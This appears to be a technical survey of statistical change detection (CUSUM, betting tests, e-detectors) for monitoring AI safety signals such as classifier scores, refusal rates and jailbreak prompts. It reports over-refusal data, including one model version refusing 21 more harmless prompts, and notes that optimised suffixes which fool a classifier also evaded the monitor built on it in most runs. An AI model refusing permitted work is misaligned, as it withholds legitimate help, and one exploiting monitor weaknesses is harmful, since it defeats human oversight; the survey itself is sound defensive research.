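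Leong did 800 runs, covering every combination of four classifiers, five shifts, two window lengths and 20 random seeds. All 800 shifted streams eventually raised an alarm. Leong counted a detection only if the alarm came after the shift and a parallel harmless stream raised none, and 694 runs (86.8%) met both conditions. The other 106 failed because of false alarms. In 68 of them the alarm came before the shift, and in 45 the harmless stream raised one. Seven runs had both problems. The average delay was 39.7 prompts with the shorter window and 45.6 with the longer one. It also depended on the pairing of classifier and shift. Paraphrases took 28 prompts to detect with a small classifier based on the DeBERTa model and 86 with Google's ShieldGemma, while the optimised suffixes took 37 with the DeBERTa classifier and 28 with ShieldGemma.

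These shifts are far larger than a rise from 1% to 2.5%, because every prompt after the change comes from the altered set. Some texts also don't match their labels, because the software cut each one to 1,000 characters. This removed the harmful passage from 200 of the 300 long texts, so the detector was responding to the harmless text that remained.

The false-alarm rate ranged from 2.0% to 9.5% per harmless stream, depending on the classifier. Each stream had only 500 prompts, and the detector could not raise an alarm during the first 200 or 400, while its window filled. That left 300 or 100 prompts in which a false alarm could occur. The average rate of 5.6% therefore amounts to very roughly one false alarm every 3,500 prompts, or about three a day for a service that receives 10,000 prompts daily. This estimate is unreliable because every control stream used the same 500 prompts, as did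 one of the 50 calibration streams.

An attack that fools the classifier can also evade the monitor. Leong collected 22 prompts with suffixes that had lowered the DeBERTa classifier's score to a harmless level. The monitor on that classifier missed them in 38 of 40 runs. A monitor on Meta's Llama Guard, which the suffixes had not been optimised against, raised an alarm in 14 of 40 runs.

### CUSUM on weak shifts

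Leong tested CUSUM on smaller shifts, using simulated scores that resembled the DeBERTa classifier's. A fixed share of each stream came from the shifted distribution, and Leong chose thresholds intended to give false alarms in 5% of harmless streams.

| Detector | Smallest share detected in at least 80% of streams | Delay at that share | Delay at a 12% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS, latest 100 scores | 20% | 365 prompts | 1,421 prompts |
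| CUSUM | 4% | 931 prompts | 88 prompts |
| EWMA | 4% | 917 prompts | 97 prompts |

At a 12% share, the KS detector also missed 45% of the shifted streams. This agrees with the theory that accumulating evidence matters most for small changes. However, the simulated scores were independent, and the experiment used only 20 shifted streams for each share and 50 harmless streams for calibration.

Real harmless prompts gave a less clear result. Because ordinary traffic is mixed, Leong combined 3,768 of them from five sources, including general chats, code and creative writing. With its threshold set on more uniform prompts, the KS detector's false-alarm rate on the DeBERTa classifier rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold on a representative sample of the mix lowered the rate to 2.6%. In one run, CUSUM gave false alarms on practically every stream. In another run of nominally the same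 experiment, its false-alarm rate barely changed, from 6.1% to 6.6%. Leong could not reconcile the two runs and makes no claim about CUSUM on mixed prompts.

The experiment probably understates the problem for a chart of flags, because Leong removed every prompt that the classifier scored above 0.5, and such a chart would record those prompts as ones. The removed prompts included 62% of the creative-writing prompts. If creative writing made up 15% of traffic, as in the intended mix, flagged creative-writing prompts alone would be about 9% of all traffic.

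### Two tests based on betting

Leong's scan martingale first converts each score into a p-value, which is small when the score is extreme compared with 500 stored harmless scores. It then bets on small p-values, starts a new bet at every prompt and keeps the latest 50. Each p-value p changes the logarithm of every running bet by

$$\ln 0.3-0.7\ln p.$$

An alarm sounds when any bet reaches 50/α. At α = 5%, this threshold is 1,000, or 6.9 on the natural-log scale. The smallest possible p-value, 2/501, adds 2.7 on that scale, so three consecutive scores outside the range of the reference set are enough to trigger an alarm. A single conversation could easily produce all three, and Leong did not test the method on conversations.

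The scan martingale raised false alarms on at most 1% of the 200 harmless streams per classifier, compared with 2.0% to 9.5% for the KS detector, and needed no separate threshold for each classifier. But Leong drew those streams from the same 500 scores used as the reference. Even if each bet is valid, the division by 50 also covers at most 50 prompts of monitoring, so the low measured rate is not guaranteed.

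The scan martingale was also worse at detecting some shifts. When the shifted share rose gradually to 20%, it detected the shift in 13% of streams with Llama Guard, while the KS detector did so in 97%. With the DeBERTa classifier, the scan martingale did better on one set of scores and worse on another. Leong does not claim that it detects shifts better.

The second method is a betting test on the average score. Its guarantee requires the exact average before the change, μ₀, but Leong estimated it from 500 scores. If the estimate is slightly off, the bets can profit from the error even though nothing has changed. In simulations of 500 prompts, false alarms occurred in 0% to 0.8% of streams when μ₀ was known, 1.0% to 4.5% when it was estimated from 500 scores, and 0.2% to 2.2% when it was estimated from 2,000. All of these rates are below the nominal 5%, but the error in the estimate remains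 as monitoring continues. A test that keeps learning which way to bet will eventually profit from that error, so a long-running monitor would have more false alarms than these figures suggest.

An earlier version of Leong's work reported that the betting test detected weak shifts better than the KS detector. Leong withdrew this claim after giving both methods the same 500 reference scores. With those scores, the KS detector needed an average of 27.5 prompts to detect an abrupt shift, and the betting test needed 35.7.

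### Refusals of commercial models over time

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) tracks actual refusals. Its system, AI Watchman, asks GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek every two weeks to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues, and records any refusals. It also submits the pages to OpenAI's moderation filter every week. Because the prompts are fixed, a change in users can't explain a shift in the results. Average refusal rates ranged from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1.

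The system has no alarm rule. The researchers looked for jumps in graphs of 52 categories for each model, and found several that no company had announced. In late August 2025, GPT-4.1's refusals on one topic about Israel rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5's refusals in the abortion category rose from 0% to 20%, a rise that came from just two pages. Five models and 52 categories give 260 lines to watch, and some will jump by chance. Over the study, there were 173 pages that GPT-4.1 sometimes refused to repeat and sometimes repeated.

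Dai and colleagues checked a similar rise in GPT-4.1's abortion refusals by running four pages 100 times each. The model explicitly refused "Abortion" 88 times and "History of abortion" every time, but never refused the unrelated "Skilled worker". It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had never done so in the regular runs. The repeats are good evidence that GPT-4.1 was refusing the abortion pages at that time, but weaker evidence of a change, because each earlier run requested each page only once, and a page with a 75% chance of refusal would still be answered a quarter of the time.

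A CUSUM on these counts would also have reacted to a change in the method. In GPT-4.1's first run, 103 of 166 refusals listed text length as a reason. From 15 August, AI Watchman retried such requests with a shorter text, and some then succeeded, which lowers the recorded refusal rate even if the model stays the same.

When the date of a possible change is known, an ordinary significance test is enough. *RefusalBench* (2026) compares three versions of Claude Opus on 141 identical prompts about biological research, with five trials per prompt. Versions 4.5 and 4.6 behaved almost identically. Version 4.7 refused 23 more prompts in most trials, 21 of them harmless, and no prompts changed the other way. The published significance tests overstate the evidence because they treat the five trials of a prompt as if they were separate prompts. Counting each prompt once still gives 23 changes to 0,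 a split that would occur about once in four million times if changes in both directions were equally likely.

### Alarms inside one conversation or answer

Most other experiments reset the monitor for each conversation or answer. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) tested a simple rule that stops a sequence as soon as its safety score, supplied by a second model, falls below a fixed threshold. To choose the threshold, they used labelled examples to calculate the share of safe sequences whose score would have fallen below each candidate value at any point. They then picked the highest threshold that kept this share, with a small correction for the sample size, within a chosen limit. A stricter version applies the limit to an upper confidence bound on the share.

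They compared this rule with e-valuators, which estimate the distribution of scores at every step and use it in a sequential test. The data included solutions to mathematics problems and conversations in which people tried to make a model misbehave. The fixed threshold flagged wrong solutions about halfway through, earlier than the e-valuators. On the conversations, one e-valuator caught the most unsafe cases but raised its alarms later. The delays cover only the cases that each monitor caught, so a monitor that misses difficult cases can appear faster. False alarms stayed within the limit except for one e-valuator on one model.

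The competitive performance of a fixed threshold here is weak evidence that it would work for monitoring a whole deployment. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe sequences that trigger an alarm, and each sequence is short. At a 5% rate, a service with 10,000 safe conversations a day would get 500 false alarms a day. The guarantee also assumes that the labelled examples and the monitored conversations come from the same distribution, but a deployment-level chart is meant to detect when the distribution changes. And detecting a rise in the refusal rate from 1% to 2.5% requires many outcomes, whereas a single score can reveal a harmful answer.

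Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, measured how much accumulating scores across tokens (words or parts of words) helps detect hallucinations within an answer. The aim was to detect the first token of a hallucination, a statement that the language model makes up. The test used 2,700 answers, 943 of which had at least one hallucination. With thresholds set for an average of 100 tokens between false alarms, a simple score for each token had a detection delay of 30.8 tokens. A better score, still without accumulation, reduced the delay to 17.9 tokens. Adding a CUSUM cut it by a further 4.5 tokens, and a neural network that took earlier tokens into account reduced it to 11.5.

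Those delays again exclude the misses. The best version caught only 24% of the hallucinations, and counting each miss as the longest possible delay gives an average of 56 to 66 tokens across detectors. The permitted false-alarm rate, one per 100 tokens, was also high, since a typical answer is about 120 tokens long. Itkin compares the results with a minimum delay of 1.3 tokens from Lorden's formula, which is only a rough guide at such short run lengths.

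The binary token labels in Itkin's data were clearly serially dependent. A token had a 0.4% chance of being hallucinated after a faithful token and a 90.7% chance after a hallucinated one, so ρ was about 0.90. The start of a run of hallucinated tokens is the change to detect within an answer, but such runs would be part of the baseline on a chart of a whole deployment. The scores were also strongly autocorrelated, at 0.94 even in answers without hallucinations. A formula that assumes independence predicted a detection delay of 5.9 tokens, and one that corrects for dependence predicted about 126. The observed delay was 11.5 tokens, far from both predictions, so neither formula could have replaced a simulation.

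An alarm can also use past evidence by waiting for several warnings in a row. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) compares alarms raised after one, 16 and 64 consecutive flagged tokens, with false alarms limited to 5%. Requiring longer runs allowed a lower threshold, which flagged more tokens but did not make the first alarm earlier.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, apply CUSUM to the prompt itself to find where an ordinary request turns into an optimised jailbreak suffix. They measure the model's entropy, which is its uncertainty about the next token. With the system prompt as the baseline, they subtract its median entropy from each user token's entropy, divide by a measure of spread, and add up the results with a CUSUM. On 1,012 attacks and 1,012 harmless prompts, the method's F1 score, which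 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.82 for Llama 2 7B, against 0.74 for the best competing method. Nearly 80% of its alarms came inside the suffix.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues subtract nothing further at each token, so the sum tends to fall little or not at all on a harmless prompt. If the values were independent with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the sum would reach a threshold of h after only about h² tokens on average, whereas the run length of an ordinary CUSUM grows exponentially with h. A variant that adds 0.5 per token had a better F1 score on all six models, even though its sum would climb steadily on harmless text. This can work because prompts are short and the sum restarts with each one, but on a continuous log it would give constant false alarms. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) applies CUSUM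 within a single answer to find the step at which a model's reasoning becomes confident.

### From one conversation to many

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) comes closest to the binary streams of the earlier sections, although it records whether each answer is correct, not whether it is safe. Each dialogue has 100 turns, and every turn has a known right answer, such as the amount left in a budget. When the models kept the full conversation history, accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within twenty turns, even when the questions got no harder. There was no stable period to use as a baseline.

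Supplying a correct summary at every turn removed this decline, leaving only the planned changes in difficulty. A CUSUM on the average of 20 turns then caught 6 of 18 changes with Llama 3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. The design contributed to the misses, because the monitor could not raise an alarm before turn 40 and some changes began at turn 34. A later version without that restriction caught 14 of 18 changes with Llama but raised alarms in 3 of the 12 dialogues without a change.

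In Şenol's simulations, accuracy started at 80% and false alarms were limited to 5% of streams. Monitoring a single dialogue gave an 80% chance of detecting a drop in accuracy within 33 turns only if the drop was about 50 percentage points. Pooling the outcomes of six dialogues at each turn reduced the required drop to 20 points, and pooling 18 reduced it to 10. This is encouraging for charts that combine many conversations, but the experiment had too few unchanged streams to verify the false-alarm rate. Even if none of 12 unchanged streams raises an alarm, the true rate could be as high as 22%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5% takes 59 unchanged streams with no alarms.

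Helm and colleagues reduced the answers of all their simulated agents at each time step to a single number and checked it against control limits. For limits based on the latest 200 steps, they prove that a sudden shift can raise extra alarms only during the 200 steps after it, because after that the window contains only shifted data. They argue that a CUSUM with the same kind of moving baseline has this weakness too. It keeps the evidence from those 200 steps, but an attacker can prevent that evidence from building up by changing the system slowly enough.

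The paper's proofs assume independent observations, which the paper acknowledges does not hold even in its own simulations. To save money, the 100 repetitions of each scenario used a simple function instead of the language model. The number monitored at each step also depends on data from later steps, so the method would need changes before it could run live.

### What nobody has tested

| Study | What it follows | Zeros and ones? | Limit on false alarms |
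|---|---|---|---|
| Leong | Separate prompts | No, classifier scores | Share of short streams |
| Dai and colleagues | Fixed texts over time | Yes | None |
| *RefusalBench* | Fixed prompts, three versions | Yes | Significance test |
| Schirmer and colleagues | One answer or conversation | No, safety scores | Share of safe sequences |
| Itkin | Tokens of one answer | No, model scores | Average run length |
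| Alshaalan and Rodrigues | Tokens of one prompt | No, entropy | None, threshold tuned for F1 |
| Şenol | Turns of one or several dialogues | Yes, correctness | Share of unchanged dialogues |
| Helm and colleagues | Simulated group of agents | No, a summary number | Width of the control limits |

No study in the table combines binary safety outcomes from many users, the dependence found in real traffic and a measured average run length. No published study seems to have used a language model's refusals or flags to test the Markov CUSUM, the binomial AR(1) charts, the risk-adjusted CUSUM or e-detectors that treat each conversation as one observation. Evidence that these methods work comes from mathematics, simulation and other fields.

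*DeepLLR-CUSUM* describes a way to calibrate such a test. Its CUSUM uses scores from a neural network and a threshold set by a block bootstrap, which resamples whole stretches of old data and so preserves the dependence within each stretch. On hourly network data and simulated shifts, the average run lengths were at least as long as intended, and detection took 1.2 to 1.3 observations.

Suitable logs are public as well. Kireyev measured refusals by 15 models in WildChat and a second collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, and puts the cost of the method at about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations, so a million would cost around $300. A million conversations would still be too few to confirm very long average run lengths. If false alarms follow the exponential rule, a million conversations without one show with 95% confidence only that the average run length exceeds about 330,000 conversations, or about a month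 of traffic for a service with 10,000 conversations a day. Confirming an average of at most one false alarm a year would take three years without a false alarm.

To measure detection delay, an experimenter would have to add a change of known size to the log. The Markov CUSUM barely responds to longer runs of refusals, so a fair comparison needs to test both longer runs and scattered new refusals.

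## How should many alarms be run together, and what follows an alarm?

A company that charts five outcomes in each of ten languages has 50 charts. If each gives one false alarm a year on average, the company gets about one a week. If the charts are also independent, about 38% of weeks pass without a false alarm. Watching for falls as well as rises doubles the number of false alarms. A team that has investigated twenty false alarms may look less carefully at the next alarm, even though it could be real.

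### Raising every threshold by ln 50

The simplest correction is to allow each chart only one false alarm in 50 years. For independent outcomes, the average run length grows in proportion to e^h, so each threshold h has to rise by ln 50, or about 3.9. If the charts are also independent of one another, the total then returns to one false alarm a year.

Charts of one deployment share users, labellers and model versions, so they are rarely independent. The bound on the overall run length survives this, and e-detectors show why. Give each stream k its own e-detector M^(k). As Shin and colleagues prove, the average of e-detectors is itself an e-detector, so if nothing has changed,

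$$\mathrm{E}\Big[\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}M^{(k)}_\tau\Big]\le\mathrm{E}[\tau].$$

Let τ be the first time that any of the K statistics reaches K·e^h. The others are not negative, so the average at τ is at least e^h, and E[τ] is also at least e^h. On the log scale, the threshold K·e^h is h + ln K.

The proof requires each e-detector to stay valid given the history of all the streams, because τ depends on all of them. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) gives a counterexample in which one stream reveals the next value of another. A deployment could produce this by logging first-stage flags immediately and final refusals one step later. A refusal might have a 1% chance given earlier refusals, but a 30% chance given that the first stage has just flagged the same request. Entering both outcomes at the same step removes the problem. Even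 without that fix, the average run length is at least e^h/2, half the original bound, if each chart is valid given its own history. This is because the chance that a particular chart has sounded by step n is then at most n/(K·e^h), so the chance that any has is at most n/e^h.

If the streams move together, the correction is too cautious, since 50 identical charts would need no correction. The correction is too small if the charts ignore serial dependence within each stream. At ρ = 0.20, the run length of the ordinary chart grows only like e^{0.6h}, so a fiftyfold increase requires raising h by about 6.5 instead of 3.9.

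After a rise from 1% to 2.5%, each request supplies 0.0080 units of evidence, so the extra 3.9 units take about 490 more requests to accumulate. This lengthens detection from 2.7 to 3.9 hours in a stream of 10,000 outcomes a day, and from 3.2 to 5.6 days with 200 test prompts a night.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas simulated 100 streams of normally distributed measurements for 400 steps. When nothing had changed, 97% of runs produced a false alarm without a correction for the number of streams, compared with 3% after the correction. When ten streams shifted by half a standard deviation, the correction increased the average time to identify eight of them from 61 steps to 104.

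### Limiting the share of false alarms

A team may accept two false alarms among twenty but not two out of two. The false discovery rate is the expected share of unchanged streams among those reported as changed. To limit it, Dandapanthula and Ramdas sort the K e-detectors from largest to smallest and report the top r, where r is the largest number for which the r-th value is at least

$$\frac{K}{\alpha r}.$$

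If only one of 50 streams has changed, it still has to reach 50/α, so this method gains nothing over the ln 50 correction. If ten have changed, each has to reach only 5/α, which saves about 290 requests in the running example. In the simulation with ten changed streams, the method took 85 steps instead of 104. With 50 changed streams, it identified 80% of them in 77 steps instead of 112.

No method with a finite average run length can keep the false share below 5% no matter when a team chooses to look. Even if nothing ever changes, an alarm eventually comes, and every stream reported then is a false alarm. Dandapanthula and Ramdas therefore let the permitted error grow with the expected monitoring time, a criterion they call error over patience. To keep the false share at or below 5% in any report made within 90 days, a team would set α to 0.05/90 per day. When nothing changes, the first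 false alarm then takes at least 1,800 days on average, a much stricter standard than one false alarm a year.

The method in *Non-Restarting CUSUM charts and Control of the False Discovery Rate* (Gandy and Lau, 2012) controls the false discovery rate at each fixed time. That suits a team that reviews all its charts every Monday, but the guarantee doesn't hold for a team that acts on the first alarm. When Dandapanthula and Ramdas simulated the method on streams with no change, about 5% of runs reported a stream at each of three preset steps, but 91% had at least one report within 400 steps.

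*Optimal Parallel Sequential Change Detection under Generalized Performance Measures* (Lu, Chen and Li, 2022) assumes prior probabilities for when each stream will change. In the same simulations, false alarms made up 3.8% of the first report from a version of this method when changes followed the assumed prior, and 92% when half the streams changed together at step 251. Few safety teams know enough about when changes will happen to rely on such a prior.

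### One chart for everything

A model update often reaches every product and language at once. Separate charts are slow to detect the resulting shift because they don't combine weak evidence across streams. Suppose each of 50 streams has 200 outcomes a day, and the rate in every stream rises from 1% to 2.5%. Each corrected chart takes 5.6 days on average to alarm, and the first of the 50 typically alarms within about two days. A single chart that pools all 10,000 daily outcomes takes 2.7 hours.

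If the rate rises in only one stream, though, the pooled rate goes from 1% to 1.03%. Even on a chart designed for that shift, evidence would build up about 35 times more slowly than on the affected stream's own chart.

Some methods keep a CUSUM for each stream and combine the results. SUM-CuSum adds up the K streams' statistics, and it also works when streams change at somewhat different times, according to Halme and Koivunen's *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026). Xie and Siegmund's method assumes that each stream has changed with a small probability, such as 10%, which reduces the noise from unchanged streams. Dandapanthula and Ramdas compared these methods on 50 independent streams with shifts of 0.4 standard deviations, with each method set to about 1,000 steps between false alarms. The table shows the average delay in steps.

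| Method | 5 streams change | 25 streams change |
|---|---|---|
| Separate CUSUMs with a common threshold | 44.0 | 27.5 |
| Sum of the CUSUMs | 37.2 | 8.0 |
| Xie–Siegmund mixture | 33.9 | 9.1 |

The combined methods don't identify which streams changed. Their thresholds in this experiment come from simulations of independent streams, so streams that rise and fall together could cause many more false alarms. Averaging e-detectors keeps its false-alarm guarantee even then, but it is poor at combining weak evidence from many streams. If 25 charts each stand at 3, their CUSUM statistics add up to 75, well above the alarm threshold of 58. The corresponding e-detectors add up to 25e³, or 6.2 on the log scale, which is less than a single chart at 7.

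For most deployments, the best arrangement seems to be one pooled chart for updates plus corrected charts for individual groups. Splitting the false-alarm allowance equally between the pooled chart and the group charts raises every threshold by another ln 2. This delays detection by 12 minutes on the pooled chart and by about ten hours on each group chart.

### When did the change begin?

As in the second section, the usual estimate of when the shift began is the first request after the sum was last at zero. *Change-point detection for Lévy processes* (2016) notes that, for continuous-time processes, the maximum likelihood estimate is the last time the CUSUM was at its floor. On a chart of refusals, the estimate always falls on a refusal, because an answer can't raise the sum above zero.

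The estimated time of the change can be too early or too late. Suppose refusals rise from 1% to 2.5% after long monitoring on a chart with a high threshold. In about 35% of cases, the sum is already above zero by chance when the rate changes and never returns to zero, so the estimate is too early, by about 235 requests on average. In nearly all other cases, the sum touches zero again after the change, and the estimate is about 210 requests late on average. These errors mostly cancel, so the average estimate is only about 55 requests late, though a single estimate can be off by much more. After a jump to 50%, the sum almost never returns to zero, so the estimate is about 120 requests too early on average.

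*Bias of Estimator of Change Point Detected by a CUSUM Procedure* (Wu, 2004) derives an explicit formula for this bias when the threshold is high. For CUSUM charts of binomial counts, Emura and Ho (2016) propose an estimator that was less biased in simulations than both the last-zero rule and maximum likelihood. They also propose a bootstrap method for constructing a confidence set.

The natural estimate of the change's size, the difference between the averages before and after the estimated change-point, also tends to be too large, as *Detecting A Single Change-point* (2022) explains. In the worked example from the second section, six refusals fell between the estimated onset at request 111 and the alarm at request 149, a rate of 15% on a chart designed to detect a rise to 2.5%. Even a false alarm on that chart shows a rate above 1.64%, since the sum can't climb at a lower rate. A team should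 therefore measure the new rate on outcomes that arrive after the alarm.

A confidence set for the onset is more useful than a single date. Saha and Ramdas (2025), in *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization*, construct one for any detector by testing every possible change-point before the alarm and keeping those the tests don't reject. They also prove that if the detector's average run length is finite, no set drawn from the times up to the alarm can guarantee 95% coverage overall. The guarantee can only apply to alarms that aren't false, because a false alarm has no earlier onset.

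*Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) gives a later version that needs no model of the rates, but the outcomes must be exchangeable before the change and again after it. It puts lower and upper bounds on the time of the change. Reviewers can re-examine outputs back to the lower bound and measure the new rate from data after the upper bound. For refusals, whole conversations are again the safer unit.

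### Labels, traffic, then model version

The labels are worth checking first, because a changed labeller would distort every later comparison. The team can check them in minutes by rescoring the fixed set of old outputs. It can then check for a change in traffic using the charts of group shares, the risk-adjusted scores and the fixed test prompts. If neither labels nor traffic explains the alarm, the team can compare the onset range with its log of updates to the model, system prompt and filters.

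A matching date is weak evidence on its own, because if updates go out once a week, a two-day range contains one by chance 29% of the time. Replaying requests from before the onset through both versions is a much better test, provided the old version is still available. An alarm in only one language suggests a local cause, while simultaneous alarms on charts that share a labeller point to that labeller or to an update.

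### Restarting the chart

After a false alarm, the operator normally resets the sum to zero and continues. This preserves the limit on how often false alarms occur. In the betting picture, the gambler discards at least e^h dollars at each alarm. Over n requests they pay in n dollars, and each is worth at most a dollar on average after betting, so the expected number of false alarms is at most n/e^h.

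A cap on the probability of ever raising a false alarm does not hold across restarts. With a cap of 5% per run, ten restarts could raise the probability of at least one false alarm to 40%. Dandapanthula and Ramdas leave open how to extend their guarantees to repeated changes, because errors from successive decisions accumulate.

Restarting also discards evidence, which is dangerous if the team has dismissed a real alarm. On a chart that averages one false alarm a year, the chance of another false alarm within a week is about 2%, so a quick repeat deserves a more thorough investigation than the first alarm. If a real fault remains unfixed, the chart for 10,000 outcomes a day will raise about nine alarms a day.

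Gandy and Lau propose not restarting the chart after an alarm, so that it stays above its threshold for as long as the problem lasts. They also cap the sum so that recovery is visible sooner. Without a cap, ten days at 2.5% would raise the example chart by 52,500 points. It would then take almost two weeks of normal traffic to come down, compared with about six hours with a cap of 1,000 points.

*A CUSUM approach to the detection of copy-number neutral loss of heterozygosity* (2017), a genetics paper, restarts the CUSUM at the estimated change-point, uses the changed state as the new baseline and tests for a return to the original state. This works when there are two known states. For a refusal rate, the new baseline would have to be estimated, and an estimate from the data that triggered the alarm would usually be too high.

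### What a false alarm and a day's delay cost

The threshold should depend on the losses from false alarms and from delay. Shiryaev's classical criterion, which Halme and Koivunen set out, is the probability of a false alarm plus a chosen weight times the expected delay. It requires a prior distribution for the time of the change. For a chart that people restart, adding up the losses over a year is simpler.

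Let a be the number of false alarms a year, C_F the cost of each, C_D the cost of a day's delay, m the number of real changes a year and r the number of outcomes a day. If d is the delay in days at one false alarm a year, the yearly cost is about

$$C_F\,a+m\,C_D\Big(d-\frac{\ln a}{I\,r}\Big),$$

which is lowest at

$$a=\frac{m\,C_D}{C_F\,I\,r}.$$

Suppose a false alarm costs $2,000 in staff time, a day of undetected change costs $20,000, and four real changes occur each year. With 10,000 outcomes a day and I = 0.0080, the yearly cost is lowest, at about $10,600, when the chart gives 0.5 false alarms a year. The threshold is then about 680 points on the example chart, and detection takes 2.9 hours. Allowing one false alarm a year adds about 3% to the yearly cost, so rough guesses at the costs are good enough. Allowing one a month would nearly triple the yearly cost.

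With 200 prompts a night and the same costs, the best threshold gives a false alarm every two to three weeks, because each extra unit of evidence takes more than half a day to collect. Detection then takes about a night and a half.

The formula assumes that every day of delay does the same amount of harm. Halme and Koivunen describe a result by Vincent Poor for harm that compounds, as when users copy a working jailbreak, which adds a small constant to the CUSUM at every step. If harm doubles daily, the constant is 0.00007 per request at 10,000 requests a day, which is negligible next to the downward drift of 0.0060. At 200 requests a day it is 0.0035, which cancels more than half of that drift.

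The same formula gives the correction for running many charts. If the four yearly changes are spread over 50 streams of this size, each stream has an expected 0.08 changes a year, so its best false-alarm rate is 50 times lower and its threshold is higher by ln 50. The formula also allows unequal thresholds. If a day's delay in detecting a change does ten times as much harm in a stream of successful jailbreaks as in the others, that stream should be allowed ten times as many false alarms.
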